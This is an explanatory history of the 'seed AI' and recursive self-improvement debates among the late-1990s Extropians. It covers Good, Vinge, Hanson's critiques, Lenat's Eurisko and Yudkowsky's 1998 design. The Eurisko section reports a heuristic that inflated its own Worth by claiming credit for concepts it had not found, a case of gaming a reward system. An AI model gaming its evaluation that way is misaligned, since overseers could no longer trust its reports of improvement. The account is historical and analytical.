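# Seed AI and recursive self-improvement in the transhumanist debates of the late 1990s

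## What is a seed AI, and who was discussing it in the late 1990s?

A seed AI is a hypothetical program that starts out less intelligent than a human and becomes more intelligent than one by repeatedly redesigning itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American programmer and writer, coined the term in the late 1990s and argued for the idea on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists centered on California. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the program as "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself to increase intelligence". It would use the intelligence gained from each redesign to carry out the next, until it passed the human level. Writers of the period called a mind above that level "transhuman". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, though in 1998 Yudkowsky mostly wrote "self-enhancement".

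The scheme is appealing because human programmers write only the starting program, which then works out the later designs, including those that no human would know how to write. Yudkowsky still did not expect the starting program to be small, and he thought coding a mind would probably be a huge project.

Yudkowsky (1999) gave a shorter definition in a November 1999 list message headed *Re: seed AI*. He said he had invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code (the text of a program as programmers write it) and can rewrite it. Rob Harris, the list member he was answering, asked how anyone would make a program "understand" something, and Yudkowsky referred him to a section of his design document. A program could meet this shorter definition and still stall far below the human level, whereas the definition in *The Plan to Singularity* also specifies where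 the program starts and where it is supposed to finish. Yudkowsky himself used the term loosely. He called Eurisko, a program written around 1980 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI, although it never came near human intelligence in general.

### Four kinds of self-change

Many ordinary programs change themselves, but most have little in common with a seed AI. A spam filter, for example, gives more weight to the words in each message the user marks as junk, and over the months it sorts mail better. The rule for adjusting the weights stays exactly as the programmer wrote it. The entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, draws this contrast, saying that machine learning has made computers better at various tasks without giving them the ability to understand and improve their own programming.

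A program can also optimize its own code. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and a good one finds faster ways of doing the same work. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can run it on its own source. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives illustrative gains of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. In practice, almost all of the benefit comes from the first pass, because the compiler runs faster afterward but can still find only the same inefficiencies, which it has already removed.

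Eurisko went further, because it could change its own method of improvement. It applied heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success, to problems in game-playing and circuit design, and also to each other. In a July 1999 message headed *Re: Seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave the example of applying the heuristic "Examine nearby cases" to the heuristic "Investigate extreme cases", which yields "Investigate cases close to extremes", a new rule that changes how the program searches. He was replying to Emlyn O'Regan, who had complained that optimizing your code to make you better at optimizing your code sounded circular and empty. Yudkowsky answered that Eurisko's heuristics had also been at work on all sorts of other problems, and that self-optimization breaks up into many small, different tasks, on each of which a change either helps or doesn't.

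In a seed AI, each gain makes further gains possible. Suppose a program improves the part of itself that detects programming errors. The better detector finds a fault, which the old one had missed, in the part that plans rewrites. Once that fault is repaired, the program plans a better rewrite of the detector, and the cycle starts again from a higher level. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued more generally that a more intelligent program can make its code more efficient, and that more efficient code, which gets more intelligence out of the same computing power, makes the program more intelligent. Only this last kind of change is recursive self-improvement, in which the system, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better". By his test, a program that acquires more memory of the kind it already has does not qualify, though it may perform better, because it has become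 no better at improving itself. A program that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify. In 2015 he knew of no working software capable of recursive self-improvement.

Eurisko is harder to distinguish from a seed AI than from a spam filter. Its heuristics could produce new heuristics, which could produce others in turn, so it already had roughly the loop that a seed AI needs. The difference is that a seed AI would keep improving, while Eurisko stopped. Yudkowsky thought it stopped because it could not program new domains, or subject areas, for itself. He took this as a historical precedent for where a self-improving program was likely to get stuck.

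### Good's machine and Vinge's Singularity

Yudkowsky inherited the idea of recursive self-improvement from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) remarked that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make,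 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines depends on a premise he left implicit, that humans designed the first one. Surpassing every human at design does not by itself mean being able to design something better than oneself. But if humans designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their work, which is the machine itself. The argument does not specify how large each improvement will be.

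This reasoning does not apply to a seed AI, at least at the start. Good's machine surpasses every human in every intellectual field before it designs anything, and people have to get it that far. He expected them to do so by learning more about the brain and by building "vast artificial neural circuitry". Yudkowsky wanted self-improvement to begin much earlier, while the program was still less intelligent than its programmers. Such a program could not be assumed capable of improving on their work, so the case for a seed AI had to rest chiefly on the advantages that a program might have in dealing with its own code.

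The word "Singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create entities with greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected these entities to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on an even shorter time scale. He called this a singularity because it was a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Vinge quoted Good's passage and thought it captured the essence of the runaway, but he did not believe the machine would be docile, because anything that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

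Vinge had more than AI in mind. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

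Vinge thought it very likely that intelligence amplification, his name for the roads that start from human beings, would be easier than pure AI, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Yudkowsky argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that AI would be easier to develop. Vinge's paper comes quite close to the idea of a seed AI where it distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that would be different in quality. He suggested that a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog might produce no human insight, whereas a dog's mind that had been cleverly rewired and then speeded up might do better. He also described how the Singularity might fail to arrive. If brains compute far more than most researchers supposed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design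 work that further progress needed. The question of who or what does the designing was thus already central in 1993, though Vinge proposed no program that would do it.

### The Extropians

The people most willing to argue about these ideas were on the Extropy Institute's email list. The Institute grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, says the Institute was founded in 1992, while *The Subculture*, an online account of the movement, gives 1990. More later recalled in the newsletter of Roots of Progress that he and another graduate student had started it with no money. The list dates from 1991, according to a notice that More posted there as the Institute's president (More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*). The notice describes Extropians as people who want to use technology to overcome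 the genetic, biological, psychological, cultural and neurological limits on human life. In practice this meant life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology, space settlement and artificial intelligence.

Extropians disagreed even among themselves about their politics. Bostrom recalls that the movement originally had a clear libertarian flavor, with "spontaneous order" among its principles. But when he wrote on the list in October 1997 that extropianism included something like anarcho-capitalism, More objected that the Extropian Principles had never contained any such doctrine, and Bostrom (1997) apologized for the mistake. Members did share some starting assumptions about technology, which shaped the debate on AI. More had no doubt that human-level AI would eventually arrive, but he had doubts about the next step, to drastically superhuman intelligence.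 Most skeptics outside the list doubted human-level AI itself and seldom discussed that next step.

The more thoughtful regulars, as Bostrom remembers them, included Robin Hanson, later an economics professor; Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer; Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; and Alexander Chislenko. Bostrom was a young philosopher who in 1998 co-founded a second organization, the World Transhumanist Association. The Institute also had some standing outside the list. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, gave the keynote speech at its 1995 conference. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Bostrom admits that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

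Yudkowsky turned 19 in September 1998 and had neither a degree nor an academic post, but this mattered little on the list. Anyone could join by emailing a one-line command, and the Institute's notice welcomed amateurs as well as professional scientists and philosophers. There were no referees. Yudkowsky put his papers on his own website and announced them in a message, and people with doctorates might answer him. More, who had a doctorate in philosophy, prompted the first design for a seed AI by challenging the claim that human-level AI implies transhuman AI. Yudkowsky began writing down the principles that would affect the outcome and realized he needed a separate page. That page was ready, or half ready, for an organized discussion of Vinge's paper in September 1998, in which Hanson, Bostrom and More also took part.

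This freedom also makes the texts harder to use as evidence. No editor or reviewer checked them, and Yudkowsky called *Singularity Analysis* "a series of educated guesses". He also revised his pages in place, so a surviving copy may differ from the text he first announced. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of his 1996 essay on the Singularity from before a 2000 update.

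### The main documents

- November 1996: *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay on how incomprehensible minds above the human level would be. Yudkowsky (1996) announced it on the list on 18 November.
- September 1998: *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the first design for a seed AI. Yudkowsky (1998) released a temporary version on 7 September and described it as about half complete.
- 1998: *Singularity Analysis*, his reply to More, Hanson, Bostrom and others after the September discussion.
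- 1999 to 2000: *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for getting a seed AI built. Yudkowsky last changed it in April 2001, having added a note that much of it had been obsolete since the founding in July 2000 of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that meant to build one.
- May 2000: *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a new version of the design, which Yudkowsky (2000) announced on 18 May with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."
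- 2001: *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the expanded successor to that version, which the Singularity Institute published on its website.
- 2002: *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a more academic statement of the theory. It circulated as a draft and appeared in print in 2007, in the collection *Artificial General Intelligence*.

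## How did the argument move from faster chips to a program that rewrites itself?

Yudkowsky's earliest argument for runaway progress, in *Staring into the Singularity*, was about computer hardware. Computing speed had been doubling roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. Human researchers produced those doublings with brains that never got faster. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the researchers were AIs running on the computers they were improving. Each doubling would still take two years of work, but the AIs would finish that work faster each time.

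Suppose that AIs match human researchers today. They need two calendar years for the first doubling. After it they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

After n doublings the speed is 2^n times what it was, and 4(1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. After ten doublings, the speed has risen about a thousandfold and only a day and a half of the four years remains, into which infinitely many further doublings would have to fit. Ordinary Moore's Law would give a fourfold gain over the same four years. In a short version that list members were arguing over in November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote, "Computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence," and added that the mathematical name for this was a "singularity".

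To date the end of the series, Yudkowsky needed the year in which computers would match the brain. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied a version of the essay from Yudkowsky's website. It uses current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to get 2021, which would end the series in 2025. But Hanson quoted a version with the date "around 2035" in a message in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, so 2021 may not be the figure he gave in 1996. Fourteen years is seven doublings, so inputs that differ by a factor of 128 would explain the gap, and estimates of the brain's computing power were at least that uncertain.

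### What the sum assumes

The series adds up to four years only if nothing but thinking speed limits research. If a tenth of a two-year cycle is spent building and testing chips, and that work takes the same time however fast the designers think, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. Progress would still be extremely fast by human standards, but computing speed would never become infinite.

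Each doubling must also take the same amount of work. If every doubling takes k times as much work as the one before, the total time becomes 4/(2 − k) years, or eight years when k is 1.5. When k reaches 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed and the AIs are back to one doubling every two years. Hanson had evidence that the work does grow. In his contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 1998), he pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's Law, because "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

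Finally, the argument holds only if no physical limit intervenes. Eugene Leitl, a list member who answered the short version in November 1996, thought that hardware was already close to one. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising, and printing circuits with light could shrink them only so far. After that, he expected no further progress until nanotechnology arrived. He also complained that bloated software was using up the gains. His home computer of two generations earlier had started in about a second and let him program at once, but his current machine required a collection of tools and "ugly incantations" first.

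The argument only requires AIs to design faster chips and then run the same program on them. It would work equally well with human minds copied into computers. Chislenko pointed out that faster hardware does not by itself produce better designs. If programmers can model a small insect now, he wrote in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, then in forty years a million times the memory and speed will give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need better methods of design, which he expected to come from "slow humans" or from automated evolution. He did not consider that they might also come from a program that redesigned itself. Yudkowsky's essay did raise the possibility of better thinking as well as faster thinking, but only as a reason why the calculation was "pessimistic".

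### Hanson's discussion of Vinge's concept

Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single claim properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on what Vinge had written, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, in up to 1,500 words each, and their comments were online by 17 August, when he posted the notice *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). The commenters included the science-fiction writers Benford, Brin and Broderick, along with Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Those who were invited but did not comment included Good, Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Vinge then answered the comments one by one, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list for two weeks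 from 6 September.

In his reply Vinge reduced his claim to two points:

- Superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years.
- Its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither point covers how fast the change would be or whether any program would rewrite itself. Vinge also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics only to describe the failure of old models, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness. His Singularity therefore differed from the point at which Yudkowsky's series ends.

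Vinge's reply also gave a reason to doubt that faster chips would be enough. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI had never arrived. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do. If each doubling raised the output of Yudkowsky's AI researchers by the amount they produced at the start, the waiting times would become 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. Ten doublings would take nearly six years, and the total would grow without limit as doublings continued, so there would be no date at which speed became infinite. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of software's "effectiveness", but he took the possibility seriously. In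 *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge 1998), he ranked the outcomes by likelihood and put a very fast transition through large numbers of small networked devices first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wanted a defense of Vinge's timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might produce superhuman AI and an unimaginable world given a billion years. Vinge was suggesting that superhuman AI could arrive within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Vinge supported this speed by analogy. People solve problems faster than natural selection does because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and machines would run such simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up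 with the speed of the processors involved, and said that history was evidence against it. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years in which the human brain ran no faster. Processors had also become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might matter only once they passed some threshold, and that total computing power was perhaps still too small to have a noticeable effect. This could be true, but if so, past progress can't be used to test the claim.

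### A half-finished design

Forecasts of faster chips could not resolve More's doubt about the step beyond human-level AI, since he had already granted that faster hardware would speed such an AI up. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called More's point "the best objection raised" because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and was "therefore answerable". To answer it, he had to turn from hardware to what a program of human ability could do to itself, which depended on how its programmers had built it.

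Yudkowsky's notes on that question became *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was already 210 kilobytes long but only half finished when he announced it on the evening of 7 September. The finished sections included ones on memory, self-awareness, goals and a sample thought, and none of their titles mentioned hardware. About an hour later he posted his answer to More, which still included computing power but added the efficiency of the code. In the 1996 argument, the AIs could increase only their computing power. A program that understood its own design could also make its code more efficient, and Yudkowsky wrote that "Understanding program architectures is the main requirement for rewriting your own program."

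Chip speeds alone no longer determined the timing, because the computing power a seed AI would need depended on how good the program was. Yudkowsky did not know whether a crude seed AI would need a hundred times as much computing power as a human brain or only a tenth as much.

The change also removed one weakness of the speed argument, its dependence on factories to make each new generation of chips. A program can in principle try out a new version of itself as soon as it has written one. But the forecast could no longer rest on decades of measurements of how fast chips improved, and nobody had measured a program redesigning itself.

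The term "seed AI" also dates from about this time. The announcement of 7 September gives "The Art of Seed AIs" as an alternative title. Yudkowsky's contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* appears to use the term earlier, referring to coding "a self-enhancing or 'seed' AI" and adding that "An acorn is not a tree." The same comment distinguishes a slow loop, in which technology raises intelligence and intelligence improves technology, from a much faster one that takes off "on a software level". Hanson had the comments online by 17 August, but Yudkowsky rewrote the end of his at an unknown date, so he may have added the phrase later.

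People were discussing the idea before either text appeared. In July 1998 Damien Sullivan, a regular on the list, was disputing what "the self-modifying AI" could become. The announcement is only the earliest securely dated use found so far, and the list's archives may well contain an earlier one.

### Vinge's concept or a specific model?

Hanson was unsure whether he wanted this design in his discussion. He asked what Yudkowsky's predictions of rapid growth rested on, if not on analogies with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered on 8 September, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that analogies were no help because nature contained no self-enhancing minds. But the design was only a half-finished document, and Yudkowsky's expectations were the only evidence of how it would behave.

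By 11 September Hanson was telling the list that he should probably stop responding to Yudkowsky, because he wanted people to examine Vinge's idea before moving on to their own. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge's idea, though correct, was "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws". He said a debate needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge, which for a seed AI meant a specific architecture. Hanson replied that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge could not defend it, Hanson would be content with general agreement that Vinge had not supported it. He also found Yudkowsky's assumptions too unusual to stand in for Vinge's, and his analysis so opaque that people would spend their time just trying to understand it. Yudkowsky answered that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". He saw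 the Singularity as an event that happened to civilizations, which Vinge had merely noticed, and not as a concept in Vinge's mind.

Yudkowsky was right that Vinge's two points gave critics little to work on. Five days later, after Vinge had repeated them, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." In a message that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he explained that he had assumed Vinge had a specific analysis in mind, but it now seemed that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

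But a specific model tests the general idea less well than Yudkowsky claimed. He argued that a sound model would vindicate the Singularity, and that the flaws in an unsound one would probably apply to every other version. A general flaw, such as a lack of big gains from intelligence, might apply to every version, but a mistake in the design of one program would not. Yudkowsky also said that his description would be irrelevant if the Singularity came from changes to human brains.

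### Yudkowsky gives up the chip argument

On 18 September Hanson turned to the speed-doubling argument after all, calling it the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. He asked whose computing power was supposed to determine the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, doubling times should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, and they had not. If it was only that of hardware researchers, hiring twice as many of them next year should halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect. The second test is rough, because some steps have to wait for others, so two engineers cannot always match one engineer who thinks twice as fast.

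Sullivan gave an example closer to the argument. Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the loop Yudkowsky described had been running for years. It had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan did not see why it should become explosive. Yudkowsky could reply that people were still part of that loop and still thought at the same speed. When he later returned to the question in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he plainly did not believe that progress in chips was simply proportional to the speed of the engineers' computers. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to the 1998 rate.

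Yudkowsky had already conceded most of the argument in his 1998 reply to Hanson. He wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. The scenario also left out "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed". He still thought it showed that the human rate of progress would be no guide once AIs could affect that rate.

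He replaced the chip forecast with his own estimate. He thought he could have an AI of transhuman scientific ability running within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project". It might take ten years with substantially less power, but existing computers would be enough. He gave no breakdown of the work, and said he believed the Singularity would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

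By November 1999, hardware had become a possible stopping point in Yudkowsky's argument. He expected the program to keep redesigning itself until it either became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology or reached "the limits of available hardware".

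## How was a seed AI supposed to understand and rewrite itself?

Eurisko was the closest thing to a seed AI that anyone had run, and Yudkowsky intended his 1998 design to get past the point where Eurisko had stopped. Lenat, then at Stanford, had written Eurisko to fix a flaw in his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician.

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics for finding new ones. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, traces one chain of its discoveries. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme examples, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors and arrived at the primes. After about 200 discoveries, however, the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM was defining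 numbers that were both odd and even. Lenat had written its heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly for numbers. When he added some new ones by hand, the share rose slightly. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's ultimate limitation to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. They recalled that making heuristics one more field for the program to explore had seemed a straightforward solution at the time.

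### How one heuristic could alter another

Eurisko kept everything it worked on in "units", records divided into named slots. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, prints the unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game. One slot lists the categories the gun belongs to, and a second points to a separate unit that holds its chances of hitting at each range. The Worth slot, a number between 0 and 1,000, started at 500 and had fallen to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could easily carry enough armor to make such guns harmless. Another slot records the unit's creator, which might be Lenat or one of the program's own heuristics.

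Heuristics were units too, each with its own Worth and creator. Their extra slots held the conditions under which they applied and the actions they took. Because a heuristic had the same format as a weapon or a number, any heuristic that could examine, modify or combine units could do the same to another heuristic. In a companion paper, Lenat (1983) proposed a single model to explain the discovery of both new objects in a field and new heuristics.

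Eurisko ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, took the highest-rated task from that topic's agenda, such as finding some palindromes that were also prime numbers, and then gathered and applied the heuristics relevant to that task. It recorded how long each heuristic ran, how much memory it used and which units it made, and other heuristics could consult those records. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it was. In some heuristics that Eurisko had written for itself, the test meant to be quick took longer than the other one. Lenat reports that this happened many times, and that the records allowed the program to detect and correct the fault.

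The slots also solved a problem that had defeated Lenat's first attempts. AM had worked by making small changes to the fragments of LISP code that represented its concepts. Lenat came to think this had succeeded only because LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to one sensible definition often yields another. The same kinds of change to heuristics written in LISP almost always produced useless rules, and often worse than useless ones. Once he had spread each heuristic across dozens of slots, a small change usually produced a rule that at least made sense. How well a program can modify itself therefore depends heavily on how it stores its own parts. Eurisko could add new kinds of slot, but Lenat had designed most of the slot language.

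### What Eurisko achieved

The program's best-known success was in a tournament for the game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 new units by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then designed fleets and simulated battles between them, about 10,000 according to Johnson. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and generated several general rules that could explain why one had won. If more than one of these rules fitted its records of earlier battles, it designed new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke another, and simulated a battle between them.

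Most human players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of its opponent's 20, and it went on to win the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armor. They then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

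These wins are weaker evidence for self-improvement than they first appear. About every twelve hours of running, Lenat read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. Much of what Eurisko found was loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough to run the ship.

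One of Eurisko's discoveries closely resembles "Investigate cases close to extremes", Yudkowsky's example of one heuristic changing another. Eurisko found that the best choice in fleet design was nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. But Lenat says the program learned this from its simulated battles, and he does not mention one heuristic rewriting another. The rule carried over to the changed game of 1982, where it quickly led to a ship with almost no defense that filled a key role in the new fleet.

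The other results were more modest. In circuit design, Eurisko found a new memory cell, though Lenat noted that it would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip. In mathematics, it evaluated about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. Eurisko had derived it from cases such as factoring, which takes far longer than multiplication. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat thought this might be because great mathematicians had already searched those fields thoroughly.

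### Where it went wrong

Eurisko had mixed results when it modified itself. According to Johnson, it made parts of itself more efficient when given a set of concepts about LISP. Lenat had stored the main control loop as a set of units, originally so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reported that its changes to the loop had "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this partly to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming. The successful edits were small and local, but a change to the control loop affects everything else the program does.

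Other faults came from the heuristics. Some did little except trigger themselves again, which put the program into an endless loop. During one run, Lenat saw the Worth of a newly created heuristic rise steadily even though it had discovered nothing. It was searching for the new concepts with the highest Worth and writing its own name into the slots that recorded their creators, so it got credit for them.

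Eurisko was meant to identify improvements through its system for awarding credit, but its heuristics could change that system. Lenat caught this case because he was reading the results. A program meant to improve itself with less and less human help would need a protected or independent way to check whether it was getting better.

In *Discovery Systems*, Ken Haase (1987), a researcher at MIT, wrote that AM's promise had not come true and that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". He still thought Lenat's work on Eurisko was unusual, because Lenat had tried to explain and fix AM's problems. Haase wrote that most AI projects were left alone after brief attention and a few examples.

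Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Eurisko could not program new domains for itself fits what happened with Traveller. Lenat had to write the 146 units before the program could start exploring. Eurisko could discover that small ships were better than large ones, but it could not have worked out from the rulebook what kinds of unit a war game required. Yudkowsky thought that a program that didn't understand its own architecture, the overall design of its parts and how they work together, could "only optimize optimizers". Lenat's complaint about bugs points to a related shortcoming, since a program that can't safely change its own control loop doesn't understand what the loop is for.

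### The parts of the 1998 design

Yudkowsky's announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI* lists the main parts of the design: domain modules, a world-model, a sequence of four abilities, symbols and memory, adaptive code, and reflexive reasoning. He explained most of them again in mailing-list messages and in *The Plan to Singularity*, so some of the details below date from 1999 or 2000. The planned AI was named Elisson.

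A domain module, or "domdule", was to contain the data structures and small pieces of code ("codelets") for handling one kind of thing. Some modules, such as those for causality, similarity and the program's own reasoning, would serve every task. Others would deal with one subject, such as cash-flow analysis. Yudkowsky credited the essential idea to the vision researcher David Marr. Marr's model of sight had a series of stages between the flat image and the solid object, each extracting more complex features than the last, and he called the intermediate level a 2½-D world. Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would need "2.5D code" rather than 2.5D vision.

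The modules mattered for self-modification in two ways. A program that could write a new module could enter a new field by itself, which Eurisko could not do. If one of its modules dealt with source code, the program could also apply that module to its own code.

The world-model was to connect the modules. Suppose the code module detects that a loop runs a million times, and the causality module contains the fact that repeated work makes programs slow. These facts are of little use until they are connected. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make most of these connections by hand at first, so two modules might work together only if the programmer who wrote one had known about the other. A later version would learn the connections by looking for similarities between the contents of different modules. The program would need this ability before it could add a module of its own design, since no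 programmer would be there to connect the new module to the rest.

The four abilities were representing, noticing, understanding and inventing:

- Representing means having data structures that mirror the basic elements of a domain and how they fit together.
- Noticing means marking those structures with simple facts, such as a resemblance, a cause or a change over time. It also covers simple ways of altering them.
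- Understanding means connecting these facts with goals and with other modules, so that the program can tell what a part is for and whether it is useful.
- Inventing means starting from a goal and producing a design that achieves it.

Yudkowsky needed to separate representing from understanding, because any program can open the file that contains its own source code. He defended the distinction against Damien Sullivan, who had argued that a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any computation, and so could understand it. Yudkowsky replied that a dog might learn to push the tokens of a computation around without knowing what it was computing, and that a brain with about 10^14 connections could not hold, let alone comprehend, the overall behavior of a process with 10^18 states. Rob Harris had questioned the claim that a seed AI would understand itself, and the four abilities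 gave that claim some content. But most of the difficulty lies in understanding and inventing, and in defining these two, Yudkowsky described the results the program should achieve but said little about how it would achieve them.

Yudkowsky explained symbols and adaptive code partly by describing Chrystalyn, an easier program that could do without them and that he wanted to build first. Programmers would choose fixed labels for its codelets. It would lack "flexible symbols" and automatic adjustment to changes in its architecture, and it could not learn a new domain on its own. Elisson would need all three abilities. A program that invented a new kind of part would presumably have to form a concept for something its programmers had never named. Its other parts would then have to adapt to the new one, or each big change would break something, as Eurisko's changes to its control loop had done.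 Yudkowsky expected adaptive code to be the next great step in programming, and was already planning a new language for it.

Reflexive reasoning would let the program apply its other abilities to its own thoughts. If it kept a record of how it had solved a problem, it could examine the record for wasted effort. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to explain everything to Elisson in a form it could manipulate, from individual lines of code up to the reasons for the design. Eurisko had records of its running times but no account of why Lenat had built it the way he did. Elisson's design also included goals, which would determine what counted as an improvement.

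Before it could rewrite all of itself, the program would have to read the code it was running, which a compiler has usually turned into machine instructions that are hard to interpret. Yudkowsky borrowed the idea of a "self-optimizing compiler" from another list member, Dan Clemmensen. It would translate machine code back into commented source code as easily as it compiled source code, so the AI could read and understand any part of its own program in memory. But Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough. He expected the result to be a superbly optimized program with perhaps a few new tricks, but "not a wholly new design with an interesting new purpose".

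### The codic cortex

The module for source code was called the "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. People see edges, shapes and depth without working them out, but no part of the human brain evolved to perceive programs. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to produce a picture pixel by pixel. An AI could have the sense for code that human programmers lack. When Emlyn O'Regan asked whether the AI would learn in some simple simulated world, Yudkowsky answered that it needed no artificial environment because it was already native to code, an environment "richer than any of us have ever seen".

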